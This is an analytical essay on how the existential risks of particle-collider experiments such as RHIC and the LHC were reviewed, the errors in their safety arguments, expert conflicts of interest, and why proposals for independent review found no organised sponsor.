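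A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospitals get about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The star argument for RHIC has around 30 steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

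Ord and colleagues also point to an actual flaw. When RHIC had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets usually survive. They offered a replacement bound of 10^-12 a year, which they called "reassuringly small". They based it on how late the Earth formed, because if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours.

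Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that this does not follow. If planets face a constant risk of destruction once they exist, those that form late are as likely to last long enough for life as those that form early, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the risk. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would wipe out a region of space whether or not it held planets yet. The original flaw also mattered more for vacuum decay than for strangelets, because people could in principle have lived to see strangelets ruin a planet or make a star explode elsewhere. Still, Tegmark and Bostrom's attempt to fix one safety argument had a flaw of its own, and Ord and colleagues relied on it without mentioning the dispute.

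The second 1 in 1,000 in their example, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. A mistake in the argument does not make the experiment more dangerous, just as a mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand does not weaken the bridge. If strangelets cannot exist, no mistake in a report about them can hurt anyone. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give this probability, and they argue that the uncertainty itself is a reason for more study. For the LHC, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument showing that it was.

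Physicists had a good answer in the black-hole case, and Ord and colleagues give them partial credit for it. A flaw in one argument matters less if another still holds. Three independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing have a 1 in a billion chance of all failing. The black-hole arguments are not independent, but their link helps, because if the decay argument failed, black holes would be more likely to stay charged. The strangelet arguments lack this advantage. Even the bounds from the Moon and the stars depend on theory, so a surprise in that theory could undermine them too.

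### What a review is worth, and where the arithmetic runs away

Even a very small risk of extinction can justify a study. Assume, for illustration, that saving a life is worth $10 million, so saving eight billion lives is worth $8 × 10^16. A $10 million study then pays for itself if it removes an extinction risk of 10^7 ÷ (8 × 10^16), or about 1.25 in 10 billion, which equals one expected death.

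A study removes a risk only if the danger is real, the reviewers find it, and someone then changes or cancels the experiment. If studies would remove only one real danger in ten, the break-even risk rises to 1.25 in a billion. Removing a risk of 1 in a million, as in the example from Ord and colleagues, would still be worth $80 billion, while removing Mangano's risk of 10^-40 would be worth far less than a cent. Whether a permanent reviewer makes sense therefore depends almost entirely on whose probability estimate is used.

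The obvious objection is that such arithmetic could halt any experiment. Kent roughly estimates that extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives. By the same calculation, the study would be worth doing even at a risk of 1 in 10^17. No human argument is reliable enough to exclude a risk that small, so every review would leave enough doubt to justify another. A critic could hold up any project by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises it against the rule that greater harms deserve attention at lower probabilities, but sets it aside for AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny.

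Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't end the world, but nobody can describe how it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. A strangelet is different because physicists can list the steps by which it would do harm. This distinction explains why dropping a pencil needs no review, but it doesn't settle how much analysis is enough once someone has described a mechanism.

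Kent conceded more to the critics, accepting that physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^-15. A full comparison of risks and benefits might then favour running the machine. But its defenders would have to argue that the benefits justify the risk, whereas Brookhaven had argued that there was no risk worth considering. Kent also thought it premature to fear that strict limits would stop all research, since no one had yet tried to apply them. For RHIC, more theoretical work and a cautious series of early runs could probably have tightened the bounds on the risk a great deal.

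The objection is stronger against a ban than against a review, because a ban gives up everything the experiment might discover, while a review costs some money and might delay the experiment. But reviews can also keep growing, as NASA's open-ended launch analyses did. With a fixed limit on acceptable risk, which no collider review had, reviewers would have known when the risk was low enough to stop reviewing and when it was high enough to worry about.

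### How a low figure removes the check on itself

Low probability estimates cannot explain every case, because sponsors were sometimes confident before anyone had calculated the risk. Brookhaven and CERN apparently started their earlier heavy-nucleus programmes without calculating the risk from strangelets, relying only on a general belief that nothing would happen.

When a sponsor did commission a risk calculation, a panel that the laboratory had chosen found the risk negligible. That finding became a reason not to appoint an outside reviewer, and without one, nobody had a duty to check the panel's work.

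RHIC went through every step of this circle. As Kent understood it, the government authorised the collider partly on the basis of the panel's first version, which gave a comfortable margin of safety. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new authorisation after the panel revised its claims, and in April 2003 the laboratory was still directing visitors to its website to the original. Later upgrades led to no new assessment because the laboratory already considered the programme safe.

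CERN did better, since its Council's president asked outside scientists to check the 2008 report. But the 10^-40 figure was given orally by Mangano, who had co-written both that report and the black-hole paper behind it. That does not make the figure wrong, and the published paper showed every step of the calculation, so critics could challenge it. CERN also helped to fund Kent's critical work, which suggests that it was not trying to suppress doubts. Still, Kent could only suggest corrections, which the sponsors were free to ignore.

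Kennedy's 1963 order avoided this circularity on paper by requiring a review even when the sponsoring agency was confident. Kent's proposal would have gone further. Society would agree on an acceptable bound before anyone proposed a particular machine, and researchers would find out well in advance whether the machine could meet it. Experts with no stake in the experiment would take part in the debate.

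## The claim that only physicists can judge

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to decide whether Enrico Fermi could build the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. The scientists knew that the chain reaction might run out of control and wreck the reactor in the middle of a large city. Compton approved the experiment without telling the university's president, the legal scholar Robert Maynard Hutchins. Compton later explained, in a passage Johnson quotes, that Hutchins could only have refused out of concern for the university's welfare, and that "this answer would have been wrong".

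The reactor ran safely. But in this explanation, Compton expected Hutchins to refuse because Hutchins would put the university first, whereas Compton presumably put the war first. He did not claim that Hutchins would have misunderstood the physics. Compton himself judged both the chance of an accident and whether the university should accept that chance on behalf of a city that knew nothing about it, although training in physics prepared him only for the first judgment.

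The claim that only physicists can judge an existential-risk experiment also combines three separate claims: outsiders cannot follow the physics, physicists check one another well enough without them, and an outsider's verdict would be wrong as well as slow. If all three are true, independent review has no point, because a reviewer whom the sponsor did not choose would be either another particle physicist, who would add little, or an outsider, who would get it wrong.

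Some American judges have accepted part of the claim. In a 1987 case about radiation injuries from atmospheric nuclear tests, a federal appeals court wrote that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate the officials' safety judgments, in a passage that Johnson quotes. Ten years later, the court that heard the challenge to the Cassini launch said it could not second-guess NASA's expertise, only check whether NASA had considered everything the law required. Respect for expertise was not the courts' only reason for deferring, because both were applying statutes that limit what judges may review.

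### The dispute over the RHIC panel

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, attacked the independence of Brookhaven's panel in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He wrote that each of the four members either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for theoretical work. He argued that career concerns can sway scientists' judgment where the science is uncertain, and that scientists, like anyone else, can be overconfident.

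Kapusta defended the panel four years later. Two of its members, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, were experimentalists who had never worked in the same collaboration, as far as Kapusta knew. The other two, Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek, were theorists who had not written a paper together before the report. Physicists also enjoy challenging one another's ideas, calculations and measurements, so Kapusta thought a physicist would conclude that the report was fair.

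These facts make it less likely that the members were lenient with one another, but they don't answer Posner's objection, because four people who have never worked together can still all want the same machine to start. Kapusta's point about the profession is more useful because it can be tested against what physicists did with the safety papers.

The panel's members had a stake in RHIC for much the same reason they were qualified to review it. Jaffe had co-written a paper in 1984 that helped develop the theory of strange matter. Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven's older accelerator and found none. Brookhaven's director would have struggled to find people who knew as much but did not care about the results. CERN had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a later article on uncertain risks, Johnson notes that about half the world's particle physicists are involved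 in CERN's research. Even Steven Giddings, the outside co-author of the main paper on black holes, already had approval for a visiting position at CERN while he was working on the paper.

Physicists can have a conflict of interest even though they would die too if they destroyed the Earth. Johnson explains this with the economists' idea of moral hazard, which arises when someone enjoys a benefit while other people bear part of the risk. The astronaut Mike Mullane once stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck to watch the fiery re-entry, although his job was to sit by the escape hatch and open it in an emergency. He accepted a slightly higher risk of death for the view, and the rest of the crew bore the same extra risk. A collider physicist could take a risk that is reasonable for a physicist and bad for everyone else. Johnson's argument is not evidence that the RHIC panel took such a risk.

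### Who found which mistakes

If physicists check one another well enough, they should have found the mistakes in the safety arguments. The main ones are these:

| Mistake or gap | Who found it | What finding it took |
|---|---|---|
| Strangelets made on the Moon might break up, so its survival is weaker evidence | Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999 | Nuclear physics |
| Strangelets made in space might decay before they reach a star | Unnamed critics cited by Jaffe and colleagues, 2000 | Nuclear physics |
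| The LHC might be able to make black holes after all | Two teams of theorists, 2001 | Theory of gravity |
| Black holes might not evaporate as Hawking calculated | William Unruh and a co-author, 2005 | Theory of gravity |
| A risk bound of 1 in 10,000 is not "comfortable" | Kent, by 2000 | Risk analysis |
| A low yearly bound does not make RHIC safe for 500 million years | Kent, January 2000 | Elementary probability |
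| Kent's published bound of 1 in 5,000 was twice the correct figure | Johnson, by 2015 | Arithmetic |

Physicists found the errors in the physics, some of them quickly. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz published the flaw in the Moon argument within weeks of the panel's report. They estimated that a strangelet would have a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus only if it was moving slower than about a tenth of the speed of light. They worked at CERN, which was planning similar experiments and had the same interest in finding them safe, so their paper is good evidence for Kapusta's view of the profession.

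The panel's revised version conceded the point, provided that strangelets form only in the way Dar, De Rújula and Heinz assumed. Jaffe and colleagues also relayed the objection to the rival argument from stars. They credited "others" with the objection that a strangelet would need to last only slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second to do harm at Brookhaven. Both papers concluded that RHIC was safe, and each contained an objection to the other's evidence.

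The question of black holes took longer to settle. According to Johnson, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might do so if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 study concluded that such black holes would evaporate at once, but Unruh then questioned the theory of evaporation, which he had helped pioneer. The 2008 paper by Giddings and Mangano gave safety arguments that hold even if black holes do not evaporate.

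Johnson suspects that CERN had already chosen its conclusion and was looking for a way to reach it, since its reasons changed while its verdict stayed the same. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who co-wrote the 2008 safety report, gave this suspicion some support in 2010. He told *Physics World* that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although he said the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate its case. But the record would look the same if theorists had found gaps in the argument and filled them, and the case for safety was much stronger in 2008 than in 1999. Even so, the 1999 assurance was more confident than the physics justified. The correction came from research into extra dimensions, and nobody had the job of looking for errors.

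### The errors that physicists missed

The specialists did much worse on risk analysis. None of the panel's four members noticed the problem with their "comfortable" margin, and Dar, De Rújula and Heinz did not notice the problem with their figure of 500 million years. Johnson compares the second error to calling a house safe for a hundred years when it stands on land that floods once a century. *Physics Letters B* published the claim. In December 1999 two Harvard physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, wrote that the two papers had decisively answered the question of safety.

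Kent, who caught both errors, was a theoretical physicist but not a specialist in heavy-nucleus collisions. Neither correction required knowledge of strangelets. Kent concluded that scientists without training in risk analysis or public policy cannot be relied on to interpret correctly what their own science implies about risk.

Kent's own mistake is also evidence against the claim that only physicists can judge, because a lawyer, Johnson, found it. The journal *Risk Analysis* published Kent's paper in 2004 with the figure of 1 in 5,000, and Johnson repeated that figure in a 2009 article. A few years later Johnson tried to derive it from the panel's report and could not. He wrote to Kent, who posted a correction in July 2015. Johnson only had to check whether the published figure followed from the panel's assumptions about strangelets, not whether those assumptions were right.

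Even the correction contains an error. Kent added that the panel's calculations could not support any bound lower than 0.37 times the stated one. For the revised bound of 1 in 100,000, this gives about 1 in 270,000. Kent's note gives 1 in 36,788, which comes from multiplying 100,000 by 0.37 instead of dividing. Johnson then made the same error in applying Kent's reasoning to the first version of the report, and got about 1 in 3,700 instead of 1 in 27,000. Neither number affects the argument about RHIC's safety. But outsiders make mistakes too, and one careful reader cannot replace a procedure in which several people recalculate the important figures.

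Repeated checks by insiders can also fail on simple points. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC exploded during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, was "dumbfounded" that the designers had missed a very simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. This ordinary engineering fault had no bearing on black holes, but it counts against the belief that a flaw must be subtle if many qualified people have missed it.

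### No critic found a disaster the specialists accepted

No critic has produced a disaster scenario that the specialists came to accept as a real danger, and this is a strong point in the specialists' favor. Critics did find gaps in the arguments for safety, but such gaps do not show that an experiment is dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions needed to invalidate the bounds on risk drawn from the Moon and the stars would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

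Most of the critics agreed that disaster was improbable. Kent wrote that specialists generally find the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets convincing. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, raised detailed objections to both RHIC papers and complained that physicists seemed more concerned with public relations than with objectivity, yet he thought the probability of disaster was "tiny". Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried, but added that he could not prove the LHC would not end the world.

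Particle physicists publicly raised little or no objection to CERN's conclusions. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga came closest to a real challenge, arguing in August 2008 that nobody could rule out a catastrophe from black holes at the LHC. Giddings and Mangano replied before the collider started. Johnson notes that they answered only some of Plaga's arguments, and that CERN's exchange with its critics ended there.

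Specialists also proposed the scenarios that took the most work to rule out. Lee and Wick suggested the dense matter that worried the Berkeley committee, Wilczek raised the possibility of strangelets at RHIC, and theorists found a way the LHC might produce black holes. Walter Wagner reasonably asked whether RHIC could produce black holes, but it could not. An agency staffed only by lawyers and statisticians would not have known which dangers to ask about.

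This is stronger evidence that outsiders cannot do the physics than that physicists need no outside check. When specialists reject a critic's scenario, they are deciding a dispute about their own judgment. There may be no better test, but their agreement is more convincing when they publish the full argument, as Giddings and Mangano did, than when they only announce the result.

### Culture and overconfidence

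Johnson doubts that the field's silence about the LHC reports means much. He relies on the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists and described a restrictive, cohesive community in which personal relationships are very important. In such a group, someone with doubts might keep quiet, and everyone has some interest in seeing the machine run.

Brookhaven's history includes an example of pressure to conform. Samuel Goudsmit, who chaired its physics department, wrote in 1957 that the laboratory should deny use of its accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were. Johnson infers that physicists who gave any support to a disaster scenario could expect serious damage to their careers. That may have been true under Goudsmit, but his memo predates the RHIC panel by 42 years. By then the atmosphere was at least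 open enough for three theorists at CERN to publish a flaw in Brookhaven's safety argument, and CERN helped pay for Kent's criticism of both groups. Traweek's work suggests why physicists might keep doubts to themselves, but nobody has shown that any physicist suppressed doubts about RHIC or the LHC.

The evidence on overconfidence is mostly historical. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a uranium nucleus might split, and Fermi dismissed the idea. Robert Oppenheimer gave theoretical reasons why splitting was impossible, and changed his mind only when Luis Alvarez showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. At the Trinity test, the chemist George Kistiakowsky stood on a mound five miles from the bomb because he expected a yield of about 1 kiloton, but the actual yield was 18.6 kilotons.

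Leo Szilard, who first proposed the nuclear chain reaction, remembered that Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's attitude serves science well, because researchers should not announce an effect before they have evidence for it. But in a safety review, the same habit can lead experts to treat an unproven danger as no danger, and a physicist may not notice the difference.

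These stories cannot show how often physicists underestimate danger, because Johnson chose cases where they were wrong. A fair count would include dangers they correctly dismissed, such as the burning of the atmosphere. Physicists also corrected the mistake about uranium themselves once experiments contradicted it. The RHIC and LHC reviewers had evidence from billions of years of natural collisions, so they were not relying on intuition alone.

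NASA's experience with Cassini is a closer comparison, because it involved a tiny calculated probability. Before the probe flew past the Earth in August 1999, NASA estimated the chance that a software error would send it off course at 3 in a trillion, and the chance that an error in its navigation design would do so at 7 in 10 billion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. That loss makes 3 in a trillion very hard to believe, though it does not prove the Cassini estimate wrong. Mangano's spoken figure of less than 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster deserves similar doubt, even if the physics behind it is sound.

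Psychologists have also found in many experiments that people give too little weight to the future, and Johnson plausibly argues that scientists and their managers do too. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody can score collider physicists' risk estimates this way, because the disaster in question has never happened. So although research on overconfidence is a reason to have someone else check a physicist's estimate, it doesn't show how far to adjust it.

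Some physicists see the problem. In a 2011 book, the particle physicist Lisa Randall criticised financial experts for shortsightedness and conflicts of interest, yet trusted the experts on the LHC. She admitted she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on them.

### Which parts of a safety case need a specialist

The record of mistakes suggests dividing a safety case into physics, risk analysis and checks of process.

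- **Physics.** How long would a strangelet last? Would a neutral black hole stop inside a white dwarf? Only people trained in the relevant theory can answer such questions, and other physicists were the ones who caught the errors.
- **Risk analysis.** What does a yearly bound imply over ten years, or for six billion people? Anyone comfortable with probability can check this. Whether the resulting risk is acceptable depends on values as well as numbers. Kent objected that laboratories left this decision to "the personal risk criteria of scientists" they had chosen to consult.
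- **Checks of process.** Who picked the reviewers, and what did they stand to gain? Has the machine changed since the review? A judge or an auditor can find out without knowing any physics.

Johnson has proposed a test for courts based on the third group. A judge would ask whether a safety assessment might suffer from defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, conflicts of interest, or fraud. Some of this requires help from scientists, but much of it requires only careful reading. For example, Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes at the LHC posed no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety report, which relied on their paper, said that they presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the report's argument a proof. A reader who knows nothing about gravity can see that the claim grew stronger each time and ask what new evidence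 justified it.

Physics and risk analysis are not always easy to separate. The RHIC panel, for example, assumed that iron nuclei are nearly as good a test as gold. A lawyer cannot judge whether that is true, but can ask how the bound on the risk would change if it were false. The person asking doesn't need to be able to answer, and in this case the panel's own calculations contain the answer.

Checks of process have a serious limit because they measure how far to trust an assessment, not how dangerous the experiment is. Johnson wants a test that lets either side win, but nearly every large collider would do badly on conflicts of interest because so many particle physicists work with CERN. A court that relied mainly on that factor might have stopped the LHC even though the physics supporting its safety was strong. Outsiders would therefore still need physicists to tell them whether a conflict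 of interest had affected the result. The sponsor need not choose those physicists. Kent, Calogero, Plaga and Unruh all knew enough to criticise the arguments, and no laboratory had appointed them to review its machine.

### Whether outsiders would have been slow and wrong

Delay was a smaller problem than the claim implies. Before RHIC's first collisions in June 2000, Kent's criticism had reached both groups of authors and the panel had revised its report, all informally and in less than a year. Colliders take years to build, so a review that began during construction need not have delayed one.

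It is harder to say whether outsiders would have reached the wrong verdict, because no court or agency ever ruled on the danger. The closest thing to a ruling is Posner's book, which weighed costs and benefits and concluded that RHIC was not worth even a small risk of destroying the Earth. Posner thought the collider's purpose was to satisfy scientific curiosity and doubted that society as a whole gained much from it. Compton had expected this kind of answer from Hutchins.

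Many physicists would call Posner's answer wrong, and they could fairly object that an upper bound on the risk is not an estimate of it and that the real risk may be zero. But his conclusion also depends on how much knowledge about the early universe is worth to people who will never study it, and particle physicists have no special authority on that question. They had good reason to keep that question from outside reviewers, because a reviewer who understood the physics perfectly might still have refused to approve the experiment.

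## Proposals without a sponsor: why no organized group demanded review

Governments rarely create a safety agency unless someone with votes, money or standing keeps asking for one. Without that pressure, a proposal can sit in a journal or book until people forget it, and nobody has to reject it. This happened to most proposals for reviewing experiments with existential risk. Critics made at least eight between 2000 and 2020, and only one is known to have gone directly to people who could have adopted it.

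### Proposals that followed the RHIC dispute

Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome, had led the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists that shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero 2001, first published in 2000), he proposed that two teams examine the safety question. A blue team would try to assess the danger objectively, a red team would make a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous, and the blue team would then respond. Calogero understood that nuclear power stations went through a similar process, in which the builder generally organised the blue team and the licensing authority organised the red one.

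Calogero wanted experiments reviewed before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling would be painful, and suggested accepting a risk of catastrophe below one in a trillion a year. He also said it would disturb him if less than a few percent of a collider's cost had gone into studying its dangers. For a machine that cost several hundred million dollars, that means roughly $10 million or more. Brookhaven's study of RHIC took four physicists less than three months.

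But Calogero's "clear preference" was for CERN to make such decisions itself, rather than an outside authority. He told a story that suggests why he distrusted politicians with them. President Mitterrand had created an independent French committee on major risks, which could choose its own topics and publish without permission. Soon after it looked into a planned high-speed railway near a nuclear power station, a one-line addition to the budget bill abolished the committee. If the story is accurate, a permanent reviewer needs organised supporters to survive as well as to get started.

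In the 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the British astronomer Martin Rees argued that an experiment with a conceivable doomsday outcome should go ahead only if the public, or a representative group, was satisfied that the risk was acceptably low. Few people were better placed to press for this after he became president of the Royal Society two years later. But he was pleased with CERN's 2008 report and seems never to have campaigned for a permanent reviewer.

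Adrian Kent proposed that society agree on risk limits in advance and consult experts with no stake, but he did not address the proposal to any particular body. He hoped for "a spectrum of carefully argued opinion in the literature". After he criticised the RHIC panel directly, the panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the risk bounds, but no government or laboratory set a limit.

In 2004, Richard Posner proposed the most powerful of the suggested review bodies. Congress would pass a law requiring a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board to review every research project in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival, and laboratories could not decide whether a review took place. Only Congress could have created the board, and no bill to do so is known. As a sitting federal judge,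 Posner was poorly placed to lobby for one.

The physicist Kapusta called Judge Posner's perspective legitimate and praised a separate suggestion that law schools train more lawyers who are comfortable with science. But he never said whether Congress should create the board. He concluded mainly that physicists should communicate better with the public.

### The request to CERN's member states

The one proposal that went straight to the decision-makers came from protesters. In March 2010 LHC-Kritik, a network of critics with an Austrian contact number, joined other groups in writing to the member states' science ministers and to the delegates on the CERN Council. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Critical Request to CERN Council and Member States on LHC Risks* (2010) describes the letter. It drew on assessments by university specialists in risk, law, ethics and statistics, and asked for three things:

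- a neutral assessment by experts from several disciplines
- new measurements of cosmic rays, to check how closely natural collisions resemble the LHC's
- no large jumps in energy before physicists had analysed the previous results

A simple majority of the Council could have commissioned an outside study. The critics say the reply they received did not address their arguments and repeated that the operators considered everything sufficient and that a Nobel laureate in physics agreed.

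The letter was dated 17 March, and CERN tripled the collision energy on 30 March, so there was no time for an assessment. The critics also opposed running the LHC at all under existing conditions, so a minister who asked only for a second opinion would have appeared to side with people trying to stop a machine that Europe had already paid for.

In later appeals, also published by the Lifeboat Foundation (2019), the network complained that member states simply referred critics back to CERN. When the subject came up at an arts festival in Linz, CERN's Sergio Bertolucci replied that peer review among physicists was sufficient control. Roger Malina, an astrophysicist who edited a journal on art and science, disagreed and wished that CERN had discussed the risks "in an open societal context", but he had no vote on the Council.

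### A treaty, a commission and a court

In 2013 the lawyer Grant Wilson argued in a law journal for an international treaty on the catastrophic risks of emerging technologies. Wilson focused on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, so colliders would have been a side issue at best. Only governments could have negotiated the treaty, and none is known to have taken it up.

A January 2014 spending law called for a nine-member commission on the cost-effectiveness of the Department of Energy's laboratories. The next month, law professor Eric Johnson and Michael Baram, an emeritus professor of law at Boston University, wrote an article in the International Business Times asking the commission to examine the risk from RHIC too. They wrote that Congress "habitually waits until after a full-on disaster" to consider risk seriously, and that courts had rarely reviewed large experiments.

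They asked then because RHIC was about to spend three weeks colliding nuclei at an energy setting of 7.3 billion electronvolts, compared with 100 billion in the original design, according to Phys.org's *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* (2014). The 1999 panel had reassured the public partly by saying that the most dangerous collisions would happen at energies well below RHIC's. Johnson told Phys.org that he couldn't say whether the collider should be shut down, only that the old assessment lacked independence and was "woefully outdated".

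The commission could have studied the question and made recommendations, though it had no power to stop the machine. Neither the summary nor the table of contents of its final report (Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, 2015) mentions catastrophic risks from experiments. Congress had asked about matters such as duplication and overhead costs, and the commission recommended more freedom for laboratories that had earned the department's trust. It did call for a standing review body, but only to check whether anyone carried out its recommendations. More than 50 earlier reports on the laboratories had failed to bring comprehensive change, so Johnson and Baram faced a general difficulty in reforming these institutions. In a book proposal, Johnson (2022) was still presenting the danger as a problem for law to solve.

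The philosopher Toby Ord suggested an international court for risky scientific experiments in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, though he expected it to forbid very few experiments. The idea was marginal even in the book. The appendix lists more than 50 recommendations for policy and research, including one to explore new international institutions, but it does not include the court.

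No government is known to have replied to Ord, but the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, did. Its *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) argues that governments are inclined to say no and that judges gain prestige by expanding their jurisdiction, so Ord is naive to expect few refusals. These are reasonable worries about a new court. The review also claims that "scaremongers excel at political debate", which fits the history of colliders badly, since two decades of warnings had produced no permanent reviewer and no known delay to a machine.

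| Proposal | Who could have adopted it | How it reached them | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calogero's two teams, 2000 | The laboratories or their funders | In print | None; no later collider review had a red team |
| Rees's public consent, 2003 | Governments | In a book | None |
| Kent's agreed risk limits, published 2004 | Governments and laboratories | In print | None on limits, though the RHIC panel withdrew its reassuring wording |
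| Posner's federal board, 2004 | Congress | In a book | None |
| Critics' request, 2010 | CERN's Council and member states | By letter | Existing safety work was sufficient |
| Wilson's treaty, 2013 | Governments | In print | None |
| Johnson and Baram's appeal, 2014 | The laboratories commission, as a study only | In a news article | Not mentioned in the final report's summary |
| Ord's international court, 2020 | Governments | In a book | None |

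### Ten dollars each

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend interests that all their members share. If a campaign succeeds, even people who did nothing benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify the effort, and members notice who isn't helping. A few people with a lot at stake can therefore organize more easily than millions who have more to lose in total.

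Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, removing that risk is worth $10 to each person and $80 billion to all 8 billion people. But if a day of campaigning raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million, that day is worth only a thousandth of a cent to the person who spends it.

The people who want the experiment have very different incentives. RHIC cost about $160 million a year to run. Assuming for illustration that a thousand researchers depended on it, that was $160,000 per researcher per year. Many had also staked their careers on the results. They did not need to start an organisation because they already belonged to laboratories, research collaborations and professional societies. Physicists' societies endorsed CERN's 2008 safety report, but nobody had a comparable organisation ready to ask for a second opinion.

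The example assumes a risk that nobody has shown to exist, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of killing everyone | Value of removing it, per person | Value to 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (the example) | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 50 million (the star-based upper bound for RHIC over ten years) | 20 cents | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | A tenth of a cent | $8 million |
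| 10^-40 (Mangano's spoken upper limit for the LHC) | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |

Olson's theory can explain why people might not organise against a real danger, since no individual has a reason to work for protection that everyone would share. But it doesn't show that there was a real danger. If the risk were one in a million, humanity would be missing out on very valuable protection, whereas at 10^-40 there would be nothing to protect against and the lack of a campaign would be sensible.

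The theory also predicts less protest than occurred. Campaigners opposed the launch of the Cassini probe, although its plutonium posed a small risk to any one person. Brookhaven met determined local opposition while building RHIC. In 1997 the laboratory disclosed that radioactive tritium had leaked from a research reactor's fuel pool into groundwater. The Department of Energy dismissed the contractor that ran the laboratory, and in November 1999 the energy secretary decided to close the reactor permanently. Although the leak had not reached anyone's drinking water, it was measurable and close to people's homes, and environmental groups already knew how to campaign about radiation.

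### No victims and little credit for politicians

The risk from strangelets involved no contamination that anyone could measure in well water. Safety laws often follow accidents, after which injured people or grieving families can testify and keep reporters interested. An experiment that posed an existential risk would have no victims unless it killed everyone. Minor accidents at the same laboratories, such as a burst magnet, provide no evidence about black holes, so they can't serve as warnings of that danger.

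A politician who proposed a reviewer would have immediately faced delays and complaints from scientists, and perhaps from a district that wanted the jobs. If the reviewer had prevented a disaster, voters could never have known it. A strangelet might also take years to do noticeable harm, by which time the politician could be out of office. Johnson adds that officials find it hard to take seriously a danger that sounds like science fiction.

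In RHIC's case, politicians had a more familiar issue to argue about, which was funding. In 2013 a government advisory panel recommended closing the collider unless the budget grew substantially. RHIC could have closed for lack of money without anyone in Washington discussing existential risk.

Public attention also came too late. Newspapers noticed RHIC and the LHC shortly before they started, when the laboratories had already spent most of the construction money. *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth* (Dacey, 2010) reports that John Ellis of CERN, speaking at a 2010 conference, suspected that many of the "billions" who watched the LHC's switch-on only wanted to see whether it would blow them to smithereens. Ellis was presumably joking about the size of the audience, but the huge publicity did not create a lasting organisation. Once a machine had run for a few weeks without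 disaster, most people had no reason to keep asking about the risk.

### The protesters and the scholars

Some people did keep asking for review. Walter Wagner, whom Dacey describes as a high-school physics teacher, went to court over both RHIC and the LHC. LHC-Kritik was still campaigning in 2012. Heavy Ion Alert, an international group, objected to the safety arguments for lead collisions at the LHC and to how the authorities regulated them. These groups were small and run by volunteers, and no large environmental or consumer organisation is known to have joined them. Environmental lawyers had heard of the problem, and the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* compared the 1 in 50 million bound on RHIC's risk with the risk targets for cleaned-up toxic waste sites.

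The protesters' demands made alliances difficult. In a debate published by *Skeptic* magazine, Lloyd Lueptow argued that the only acceptable risk is zero when the Earth is at stake, and that the LHC should wait for a debate the public could follow. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote a rebuttal. A public debate is a reasonable request, but no activity could pass a test of zero risk. Calogero observed that even breathing has some nonzero chance of ending the world. A reviewer needs a limit that some experiments can meet, so campaigners who demand zero risk are in effect asking for a ban.

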